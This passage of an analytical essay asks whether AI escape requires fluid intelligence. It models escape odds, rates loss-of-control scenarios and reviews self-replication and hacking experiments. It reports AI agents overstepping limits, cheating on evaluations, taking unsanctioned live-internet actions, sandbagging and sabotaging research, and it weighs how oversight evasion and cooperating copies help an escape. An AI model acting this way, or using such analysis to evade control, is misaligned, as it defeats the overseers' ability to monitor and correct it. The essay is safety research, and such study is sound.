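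Failure is rarely free, however. Let *d* be the probability that a failed try ends the whole plan, and let the agent otherwise try as often as it likes. Write *r* for its chance of eventually passing a step. Either the first try succeeds, or it fails without ending the plan and the agent is back where it started, so

*r* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*r*

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

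| *d* | Familiar step | Unfamiliar step | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 92% | 70% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 69% | 21% |
| 30% | 98.4% | 27% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 95% | 10% | 0.0016% |

The bottom row shows the case of a single try. The formula also means that unlimited tries multiply the odds of passing a step by 1/*d*, so the odds become 20 times as high if one failure in 20 is fatal.

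When failure has serious consequences, the unfamiliar steps lower a plan's chance of success far more than the familiar ones do. At *d* = 30%, a plan of 40 familiar steps would succeed about 53% of the time, and making four of them unfamiliar cuts that to 0.3%. So the skeptics are right that novelty can be the bottleneck. They are also right that skill at unfamiliar things matters. With 20 tries per step and no penalty for failing, an agent that succeeded on 10% of its tries at unfamiliar steps would have a 60% chance of completing the plan, while one that succeeded on 1% would have only a 0.1% chance. If the agent could not do one of the steps at all, no number of tries would help.

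Testers can't easily tell whether an ability is absent or just weak. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that a run of failures does not prove the true success rate is zero. An agent with a 10% chance of success per try has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and a tester who stopped there might well record that it cannot do the task.

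Besides getting caught, *d* covers an agent running out of money, locking itself out of an account or breaking the thing it was working on. It also covers mistaking a failure for a success and moving on, which ends the plan even if nobody notices. But an agent that can rehearse a step on its own copy of some software can fail there without risk. In a real plan, *d* would therefore differ from step to step, and opponents who adapt could raise it as the plan went on.

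### When does another try help?

The 60% figure assumes that the agent has a one-in-ten chance of success each time it tries an unfamiliar step. But an agent that succeeds at unfamiliar steps "10% of the time" might instead be able to do one such step in ten every time and the rest never. A test that gave it one try at each of many steps could not distinguish these cases. In the second case, retries don't help, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, however many tries the agent gets.

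Real agents seem to be somewhere in between. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's records of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks, many of which the systems had attempted several times. In 83% of cases, a system's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, with a chance of success that depended only on how long the task takes a person, the figure would have been about 60%.

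That comparison doesn't show that one attempt influences the next. Tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI system, and this alone would make attempts at the same task all succeed or all fail. The consequence for the 40-step plan is much the same either way, because an average success rate combines some steps that the agent will nearly always pass with others that it will nearly always fail, and retries help with the steps in between.

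*Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on 25 banking tasks, giving each model eight attempts at each task. In one setting, an Opus model from Anthropic succeeded every time at 6 tasks, sometimes at 11 and never at 8. A Gemini model from Google didn't succeed every time at any task, but it succeeded at least once at 19, compared with 17 for Opus. A bank would presumably prefer Opus, but the erratic Gemini model would be slightly better for an agent that needs to succeed only once and can tolerate failures.

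Opus may have been capable of some of the eight tasks it never completed. If it had a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt, it would still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

Retrying also helps only if the agent tries something different. An agent that enters the same wrong command 20 times has in effect tried once. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a newer model, and found the newer one much more likely to adapt to its mistakes instead of repeating them. But agents still struggled when they had to find information themselves or got no clear feedback. Without feedback, an agent has no signal that it should try again.

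Someone whose printer won't work can try the usual remedies one by one without any insight. A persistent agent can do the same with a far longer list. Fluid intelligence matters when none of the remedies works, because more patience won't help and the agent has to think of something that isn't on the list. Threat modelers are betting that agents will rarely get stuck this way, or that random variation will occasionally produce the missing idea.

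It is also unclear whether success rates stay the same over a long plan, as the model assumes. Ord has changed his mind about this, and more recently concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If so, long plans are more likely to succeed than the one-try calculation suggests.

Zhao replies that the data can't show this. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks have higher rates than others, agents fail early on the hard tasks. The attempts that last longest are then mostly at easy tasks, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it hasn't fallen on any task. To avoid this problem, Zhao compared repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models in an older METR data set, the results counted against a declining failure rate, but only under assumptions that the data can't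 verify. In the newer data set, the answer depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times.

### What are a thousand copies worth?

At *d* = 30%, one agent completes the plan about 0.3% of the time. If 1,000 copies attempt it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This result depends mostly on the copies succeeding or failing independently. But copies of a model have the same weights, so if one has a blind spot, they all do. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some step is impossible for this model, and that if every step is possible, each copy has a 3% chance of completing the plan. A single copy still has a 0.3% chance overall. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies succeeds is now only about 10%, barely higher than for 100 copies, because there is a 90% chance that they all get stuck at the same step.

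The correlation between any two copies in this example is only about 0.03. When success is rare, even a slight tendency to fail together can remove most of the advantage of having many copies.

Measured correlations are much higher, at least in forecasting. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was right. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth is

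*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation. With *ρ* = 0.70, ten copies are worth 1.38 forecasters and 1,000 copies about 1.43. Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to a stage of training that teaches models to produce the answers people prefer. Models from four different families had a correlation of 0.40 with one another, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

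These figures don't apply directly to an escape. They measure how much a group's pooled judgment improves as the group grows, whereas an escape plan needs only one copy to succeed, and that might be an eccentric copy that is usually wrong. The models were also small, and the questions had only two possible answers. But the finding that copies of one model are a poor substitute for a varied group does apply.

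Mixing models from different companies probably helps an attacker somewhat, but their chances can't be multiplied as if the models failed independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because any sensible forecasters will be wrong together when something unlikely happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that there is no neutral measure of how much models agree, because the result depends on what one would expect from independent models and on which models and questions one compares.

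The estimates so far are for copies that work separately, and they may be too low if the copies cooperate. Suppose ten copies attempt each step, and whenever one passes, it shares the result and replaces the copies that failed. At *d* = 30%, ten separate copies would have a 3% chance that at least one completed the plan. Ten cooperating copies would have an 84% chance, since the group gets stuck only if all ten fail at the same step.

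That assumes a copy's failure harms only that copy. If any fatal failure exposes the whole group, cooperating copies do no better than a single agent that can keep trying, and their chance goes back to 0.3% however many there are. A security team therefore does far more good by tracing one intruder to all the others than by only shutting down each intruder it finds. Dispersal makes tracing harder, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that agents spread over many places have no single off switch.

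### Which numbers do people disagree about?

Skeptics and threat modelers can both accept this arithmetic. They put different numbers into it.

A skeptic who argues from AI's lack of fluid intelligence assumes that an escape has many unfamiliar steps and that *p* is close to zero on them. Both assumptions affect the chance of success. With eight unfamiliar steps instead of four, that chance falls from 21% to about 5% at *d* = 5%. If Chollet is right that memorization is enough for almost anything in a static world, the number of unfamiliar steps depends largely on how much the world changes while the AI carries out its plan.

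Threat modelers think most of the plan is routine and that *p* is low but positive on the rest. They also tend to assume that most failures go unnoticed, so *d* is small. Karnofsky expected a large population of AI systems to find places where people couldn't shut them down, which would lower *d* further as the plan went on. How agents perform when something blocks their way has to be measured, and ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that *p* has risen on at least one kind of unfamiliar problem.

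A security engineer might accept the threat modelers' view of AI abilities and still expect the plan to fail, because she thinks *d* is high. Her skepticism about escape would depend on how well people watch their systems, not on AI lacking fluid intelligence, so she would remain skeptical even if an AI solved every puzzle.

METR's most recent assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined whether AI models could begin a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that these models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

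That fits a plan whose early steps, unlike its later ones, are familiar and tolerate mistakes, although METR did not describe it that way. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and its assessment ended before the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 came out. The companies could also have withdrawn at any point without METR disclosing it, so the report is a less independent check than an audit would be.

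## How much novelty would each loss-of-control scenario involve?

The premise that escape requires fluid intelligence has to hold for every scenario in which people lose control, and researchers discuss very different ones. In the mildest, an agent oversteps its limits during a task or runs without authorization inside its developer's systems. A more independent system might copy itself to outside computers and support itself there. AI systems that do AI research might bias or sabotage it. In the most dramatic scenario, AI systems seize power against organized resistance. People could also lose control quietly, by handing over decisions to AI until they can't take them back.

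These six scenarios are ordered roughly by how much would have to happen, but their novelty doesn't rise steadily.

### What abilities would a system need?

Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities relevant to loss of control. The first two columns below paraphrase their list. The last column is a judgment about how far a system could get with methods it already has, a question they don't address.

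| Ability | What it covers | How far would familiar skill go? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Planning, delegating, using tools and reaching goals "in spite of obstacles" | Depends on the obstacle |
| Deception | Systematically giving others false beliefs | Far, until someone checks the story |
| Theory of mind | Working out what people believe and want | Far |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its setting, such as whether it is in a test | Fairly far |
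| Oversight evasion | Getting around monitoring or disabling it | Far with known monitors, less far with secret ones |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to believe or do something | Far |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making and maintaining copies or variants in various circumstances | Far for copying, less far for adapting |

Fluid intelligence isn't on the list, which Bengio and colleagues describe as incomplete. The closest entry is reaching goals "in spite of obstacles", which could include anything from an expired password to a trap that a security team designed yesterday. The usual remedies would solve the password problem, but perhaps not get an AI system past the trap.

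Bengio and colleagues define these abilities by a system's visible behavior and its effects. By that standard, a system that gets past an obstacle with a remembered trick has the ability as much as one that uses insight. Premise 2 therefore isn't true by definition, though it could still be true in practice if only insight would get a system past the obstacles it would really meet.

According to Bengio and colleagues, experts don't agree on which combination of abilities loss of control would require, or at what level, so neither the skeptics nor the threat modelers can appeal to a consensus. Bengio and colleagues also say the abilities would have to work together over long periods outside the laboratory, which favours the skeptics. A system could have practised every part of a plan but never the whole, and fitting the parts together would then be new to it.

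A rough scale is enough to compare the scenarios. A scenario's demand for novelty is low if familiar methods would work at every stage. It is medium if the system has to improvise at some stages but can postpone them, try again or find an easier route. It is high if people keep creating new obstacles that the system can't avoid.

### Oversteps and unauthorized runs

An overstep has few stages and requires little novelty. An agent working on a task reaches a limit that blocks the easiest way forward, and goes that way regardless. The action may be routine, such as opening a file or running a command, and off limits only because a rule forbids it in this case. Staying within the limits can even take more ingenuity than breaking them, because an agent that respects the rule has to find another way to finish the task or recognise that there isn't one. The user or operator would respond, often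 after the fact. The episode may last only minutes, and a failed attempt usually has no consequences for the agent.

The people in charge can also fail without the agent doing anything clever. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a language model to help generate about 250 ways control of an AI system could break down, and condensed them into about 30 types. In one type, the controller sees exactly what the system is doing but lacks the expertise to recognise it as a problem. In another, the controller understands the task more broadly or narrowly than the person who assigned it.

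Stix and colleagues think even severe loss of control could start with a malfunction in a system with no misaligned goal, if people have given the system enough access and authority. However, accidents are usually easier to contain than opponents. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares such accidents to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. In his view, a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people step in.

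A rogue deployment, METR's term for an unauthorized run inside the developer's own systems, would require an agent to start processes that nobody had asked for, pass them off as ordinary work and keep them running while staff changed the systems around it. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the policy institute IAPS, lists this separately from an AI leaking its own code or corrupting the development of later models. Starting the processes would be routine, since developers already use agents to start and manage jobs on their computers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them. They think these systems could plausibly have less scrutiny and weaker safeguards than public ones, but acknowledge that there is no public evidence either way.

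Later stages are less routine. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a system that gradually spreads across the company's infrastructure, changes how its successors are trained and creates hidden copies, until people can hardly intervene. To stay hidden that long, the system would have to evade monitoring that it may not know about and that can change without notice. This would be easier for an agent that helps maintain the monitoring software, because little about the monitoring would be new to it.

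The developer's security staff would also face something new when responding to an escape. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares AI systems inside an organization to employees who misuse their access, and finds that programs for catching such employees have not yet adapted to AI. The argument from fluid intelligence is only about how well the AI system copes with novelty, but whether an escape succeeds also depends on how well people cope with it.

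To do lasting damage, an unauthorized run would probably have to continue for weeks or months. Staff who discovered one copy could end the run if they then traced the others. The novelty required is therefore low for starting such a run and medium for continuing it, which fits METR's conclusion about the companies' internal models. As long as the company can switch off its own machines and bear the consequences, nobody has lost control in the sense Bengio and colleagues use.

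### Copies on outside computers

To operate outside its developer's control, an AI system would have to copy its weights out, find computers to run on, pay for them or use them without permission, and replace any copies it lost. The threat modelers point out that much of this is routine online work.

Some obstacles are familiar but still hard to overcome. Bengio and colleagues report that the models they reviewed could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. These checks work because a system without a passport or a face has trouble passing them, however well it understands the procedure. Skeptics can cite such failures as evidence that escape is difficult, but not that it takes fluid intelligence.

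The system would have to last indefinitely, and hosting companies, AI developers, security researchers and the police could all act against it. Losing one copy would not end the episode. Suppose defenders remove a copy before it reproduces with probability *q*, and that otherwise it leaves two copies in its place. Let *x* be the probability that all the descendants of one copy eventually disappear. Either the copy goes at once, or both of its successors' lines have to die out, so

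*x* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*x*²

The solution is *x* = *q* / (1 − *q*) if *q* is below 50%, and *x* = 1 otherwise. At *q* = 40%, the descendants of one copy disappear with a probability of about 67%. With ten initial copies whose fates are independent, the probability that all their descendants disappear is 0.67¹⁰, or about 2%. If the defenders then find a countermeasure that works on every copy and raises *q* to 60%, the whole population will eventually die out, however large it has become, unless some copy finds a way around it.

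These numbers are invented, but they show where novelty matters in this scenario. The system can tolerate many ordinary failures, but not an unfamiliar countermeasure that affects all its copies. Familiar skills could be enough against defenders who react slowly, and the system could move to wherever conditions were easiest. The rating is therefore medium, but it would be high if defenders in many countries worked together and kept changing their methods.

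### AI systems that do AI research

AI companies are beginning to let AI systems run experiments on other AI systems, including safety experiments. If the results mislead people, the mistakes can carry over into the next model, which people may then trust and deploy. Researchers and auditors checking the work would have to catch the problem before people act on the results.

Loss of control could happen without anyone intending it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The agents help to argue that each new generation of agents is safe, and people hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them. The paper argues that this could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive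 them. Researchers can't release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they have to test substitutes for the real situation. They would probably also find an agent's mistakes harder to spot than a human colleague's.

Poor handling of novelty makes automated alignment research riskier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 further trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored almost as well on Petri, an automated test of alignment, as the version Anthropic released. Giving the automated researchers a direction chosen by people did not improve their results, which might tempt a company to stop providing one. But the paper also warns about failures that have no test yet, because they are new or were too minor to measure in weaker models. An AI researcher that fixed familiar failures but missed new ones would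 produce models that passed every existing test and still had the new failures.

Deliberate sabotage is more demanding, because the system has to keep its colleagues from noticing. But dishonest human researchers have long used the methods listed in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), such as reporting only the best runs or tampering with the scoring. The paper notes that current models can't do all research tasks alone and do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of secretly underperforming.

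Researchers who discovered sabotage by an AI system would recheck all the work it had contributed to, which could end the sabotage. An unintended bias might never prompt such a review, because there is no deliberate wrongdoing to discover. The novelty required is low for bias and medium for sabotage that has to survive repeated checks.

Neither outcome is itself loss of control, but either could lead to it if the next system has more fluid intelligence than the one that helped to build it. So even if today's systems could never escape, they could still contribute to loss of control by making people trust a successor that could escape.

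### Seizing power against resistance

To take power from people trying to keep it, AI systems would have to gather resources and allies, gain control of things people depend on, stop governments and armed forces from reversing this, and keep power permanently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) distinguishes a quick, open takeover from a slow build-up of threats and weaknesses that ends in loss of control at some trigger point. Human coups and conquests are precedents for parts of either version, but not for the whole. The opponents would also include most of the world's institutions, which would learn from each attempt.

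Carlsmith gives the most careful statement of what such systems would need. His argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system does better than the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
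- Strategic awareness: the model it plans with represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Advanced capability comes closest to requiring fluid intelligence, because a system probably could not outperform the best scientists without solving problems for which it had no method. But Carlsmith requires advanced capability only on some set of powerful tasks, and a system might qualify through hacking or persuasion, where known techniques can achieve a lot. He also rejects the common contrast between "narrow AI" and general intelligence because it conflates the ability to learn a task with the ability to perform it. Chollet draws nearly the same distinction, and Carlsmith's condition is about performance.

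Planning doesn't require fluid intelligence either. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a program that masters board games by playing against itself, as an agentic planner, and he explicitly doesn't assume that a planner can modify itself or keep learning while in use. But a planner needs a model that fits its situation. If the situation changes in ways the model doesn't cover, the planner's plans will fail until it revises the model, which may require fluid intelligence.

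Strategic awareness is mostly knowledge. In Carlsmith's account, a strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if, for example, it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo could not do this because it modeled only the game of Go, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about money, computers and politics.

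None of the three conditions strictly requires fluid intelligence, but a successful takeover still might. Carlsmith tried to choose conditions that were necessary for danger, not sufficient, and he doubted that any threshold of capability would be both. His full argument has six premises. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, and the fifth is that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A skeptic can accept the fourth and use novelty to dispute the fifth, because a system would face many more obstacles once people fought back. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises would come true by 2070 at about 5%, though a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

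The high novelty rating assumes that the two sides are fairly evenly matched. If AI systems already ran most factories, networks and weapons, they would have less need to improvise, just as a chess player with an extra queen doesn't need brilliant moves. An early failure would probably end the attempt because it would alert everyone else, but a late one might not.

### Handing over decisions

In the remaining scenario, AI systems may not try to seize anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power.

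Economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also steer them without meaning to, because these institutions can't function without people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, a share that has barely moved in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have to please people, and governments that depend on taxes need a population able to work.

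If AI does the work instead, this second kind of influence fades. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Workers stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. A state that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. The economy may grow quickly, so people can become richer while their influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues add that making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough to prevent this.

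Voters, regulators and companies would have to respond over years or decades, and no single failure would stop the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly attributes gradual loss of control to many AI systems rather than to one agent or decisive event. It classifies the competence of the systems involved as variable.

Poor handling of novelty is no protection here and may add to the danger. People decide how far to trust a system mostly by how it performs in ordinary conditions. Suppose a company's staff get 3% of ordinary cases wrong and an AI system gets 1% wrong. When conditions change, which affects one case in 50, the staff get 10% wrong and the system 40%. The overall error rates, again with invented numbers, are

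- staff: 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 10% ≈ 3.1%
- AI system: 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 1.8%

A sensible manager who compares the averages chooses the AI system. But unusual cases tend to come together, as in a financial crisis or a war. Then the system gets four cases in ten wrong, and the staff who would have done better have left or are out of practice. If the system had been worse at ordinary cases too, the manager would never have relied on it. The harm here comes from combining great skill at familiar problems with weakness at new ones, the same weakness that is meant to be a reason to feel safe in the argument from fluid intelligence.

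Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that people come to depend on AI. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it to help. In an experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI help, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Both results concern individuals doing narrow tasks, so they show how dependence can begin but don't show that a whole society would be unable to reverse it.

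A skeptic has two good replies. First, early, visible failures may lead people to take decisions back from AI while they still can. Second, in the full scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI replaces people in almost every role. If AI systems could not handle new problems, people would keep the work that involves such problems, and with it much of their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies a shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption looks weaker if AI still needs people whenever something unexpected happens.

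These replies are stronger against complete replacement than against dependence. People could become unable to run a power grid or a payment system without AI long before AI could do every job, so dependence would demand little novelty. Complete replacement would demand a medium amount, because AI systems would have to deal with new problems throughout the economy but could usually try again after mistakes.

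### How firm are the ratings?

| Scenario | Who would respond | How long it must last | Does one failure end it? | Is it loss of control? | Novelty demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstepping limits during a task | User or operator | Minutes or hours | Rarely | No | Low |
| Unauthorized run inside the developer | Developer's security staff | Weeks or months | Yes, if staff trace every copy | Only if people can no longer remove it at a bearable cost | Low to start, medium to continue |
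| Replication on outside computers | Hosting companies, developers, police | Indefinitely | Only if it affects every copy | Possibly | Medium |
| Biased or sabotaged AI research | Researchers and auditors | Until people act on the results | Often for sabotage, seldom for bias | Only through a later system | Low for bias, medium for sabotage |
| Seizing power against resistance | Governments, armed forces, the public | Permanently | Probably, if it comes early | Yes | High |
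| Gradual disempowerment | Voters, regulators, companies | Years or decades | No | Yes, in the passive form | Low for dependence, medium for complete replacement |

The table partly supports the skeptics on scenarios in which a system actively resists people. The easiest of these are mostly not loss of control, and the clearest case of loss of control demands the most novelty. Premise 2 is most plausible for an open struggle with a prepared opponent and least plausible for dependence, which requires no improvisation from the AI.

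Every entry in the last column and most of the durations are judgments. No one has measured how much novelty these scenarios contain. Bengio and colleagues list detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence, and add that abilities may interact in ways researchers don't yet understand. The more established comparisons are also rough. Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios by severity and persistence, but they estimated both from economic impact, used arbitrary scales and left out gradual disempowerment because it was too uncertain.

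The ratings also depend on the system. A countermeasure that is new to one agent may be routine for another whose developer trained it on network defence, so the same scenario can require less novelty from the second agent. The ratings for oversteps and replication are the easiest to check, because testers can put obstacles in an agent's way and count how often it gets past them. Nobody can run that kind of test on a seizure of power or the slow decline of human influence, the two clearest cases of loss of control.

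## How do AI agents handle obstacles in controlled tests?

An AI system would have to get past a series of obstacles to copy itself to outside computers, and researchers have recreated some of these in the laboratory. Their tests bear on premise 2, the claim that escape requires fluid intelligence, because they show how far agents get with the skills they already have. Where an agent fails also gives some indication of whether it met something new or mishandled routine work.

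### Replication in pieces

RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025 for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks replication into small tasks in four areas: obtaining resources such as computing power, copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems, setting the model up on new computers and keeping it running there. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

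If the ten tries are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Testers scored each task separately, so no agent had to build on its own earlier work.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models' success rates on AISI's replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, a rise that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates to between 2023 and 2025. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

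An AI agent's trouble keeping access to a computer is better evidence for premise 2 than trouble getting access, which may only reflect cloud companies' identity checks. To keep access, the agent may have to deal with changes made by an owner who has noticed the intrusion.

### Replication from start to finish

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole process of self-replication. They gave 32 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ten trials each. The agent had to copy its model and harness to a separate virtual computer and start them there. A trial counted as a success if the copy ran and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in 70% of its trials.

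The agents had a lot of help. Their instructions included the login details for the second computer and where to request it, and their own files included scripts for starting the model. Pan and colleagues call the first stage "resource acquisition", but using a supplied password is much easier than finding and paying for a computer. But they did make the agents work out the procedure themselves, and they left some necessary software off the list of requirements to see whether the agents would notice.

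The study's most useful evidence on premise 2 is its record of what happened when something went wrong. Pan and colleagues checked the logs by hand to see whether the agents overcame each obstacle. The obstacles included choosing the wrong command, using the right command incorrectly, and failing to prepare the computer properly. The more capable models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, overcame about 90% of their obstacles. A small Mistral model that never managed to replicate itself overcame about half the share that the larger Mistral model did.

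In one successful trial, an agent didn't know how to start its own model. Its first command failed, so it corrected a setting and tried again. It then guessed where a file was, read the file to find out why the guess was wrong, and searched until it found the right one. This is the kind of persistence the threat modelers have in mind. But the conditions were favourable, because each mistake produced an error message and none did lasting harm.

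Pan and colleagues also tested one of the stronger models on computers with missing software, network connections already in use or too little disk space. It succeeded in each case, sometimes by stopping other programs or deleting files. All three problems are familiar to system administrators, so the result is better evidence of competence than of fluid intelligence.

The paper's statistics don't separate the two either. Success correlated at 0.69 with a general benchmark score. The paper lists the abilities most closely linked to success as language and coding in one passage, and as reasoning, language and following instructions in another.

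The experiment in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by researchers at Palisade Research, withheld the most important help, the login details for the second computer. The agent had to find a weakness on its own and break in before it could copy anything. The open-weight Qwen models then copied themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead.

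The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Gained full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

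OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in 15% of all its runs.

The Claude models almost always managed to break in, which seems to be the stage that requires the most ingenuity. Opus 4 usually failed to move the files, and Opus 4.5 usually failed to get the copied model to answer. The researchers attributed most of the open-weight models' failures in the copying stage to agents running out of room for text or transfers taking too long. These are failures at long, tedious work, and Anthropic's models had largely overcome them within nine months.

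The targets were easy, though. Each had a single weakness of a common type, so the agents dealt with new examples of familiar problems. The targets had no defences and kept login details where real systems rarely do. The instructions also told the agents which machine to attack. The researchers did not test whether an agent could find vulnerable computers powerful enough to run it, which they think would be the hardest step outside a test.

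The copies could make more copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from its first computer to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In repeated tests, the larger Qwen model produced a working copy in 19% of runs at the first target, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one try, a chain of all three would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

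Each target had a different weakness, yet the agents gained full control of the second and third targets more often (94% and 96% of runs) than the first (64%). The success rate fell because of failures afterwards, while the agents were copying and starting the model. That task was much the same each time, so the decline doesn't seem to reflect difficulty with novelty.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

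AISI has also tested agents on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, Tech Jacks Solutions reported that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May, but had not been able to check that figure against AISI's own account.

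If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, a 96.3% chance of passing each step would give it a 30% chance of finishing, and a 98.4% chance would give it a 60% chance. A modest gain in reliability can therefore double an agent's chance of finishing. But each version made only ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would still have about an 18% chance of getting at least six of those successes.

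Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete the 32-step attack. It passed 71.4% of AISI's separate expert-level tasks but completed the attack in only 2 of 10 attempts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the separate tasks are not steps of the attack, but they fit the skeptics' point that skill at the parts of a plan doesn't guarantee completing the whole plan.

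The simulated network had no active defenders to look for the intruder, change the passwords or disconnect a computer. In the model of the 40-step plan, the risk of getting caught therefore adds almost nothing to *d*, the chance that a failed try ends the whole plan. An agent could still run out of its computing budget. AISI found that raising that budget let agents solve harder tasks, which suggests that persistence helps when nobody is there to stop it.

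Test scores may also include successes achieved in ways the testers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and in one challenge agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. Cheating makes a score a worse measure of the skill being tested. Cheating also bears on premise 2, because an agent that can't solve a problem as intended may look for an easier way around it.

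### Long tasks and messy ones

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. METR records how long skilled people need for each task, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rates. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

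success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is four hours and *β* is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The hours are human working time, so the horizon isn't how long the agent can run, and the agent may finish much faster.

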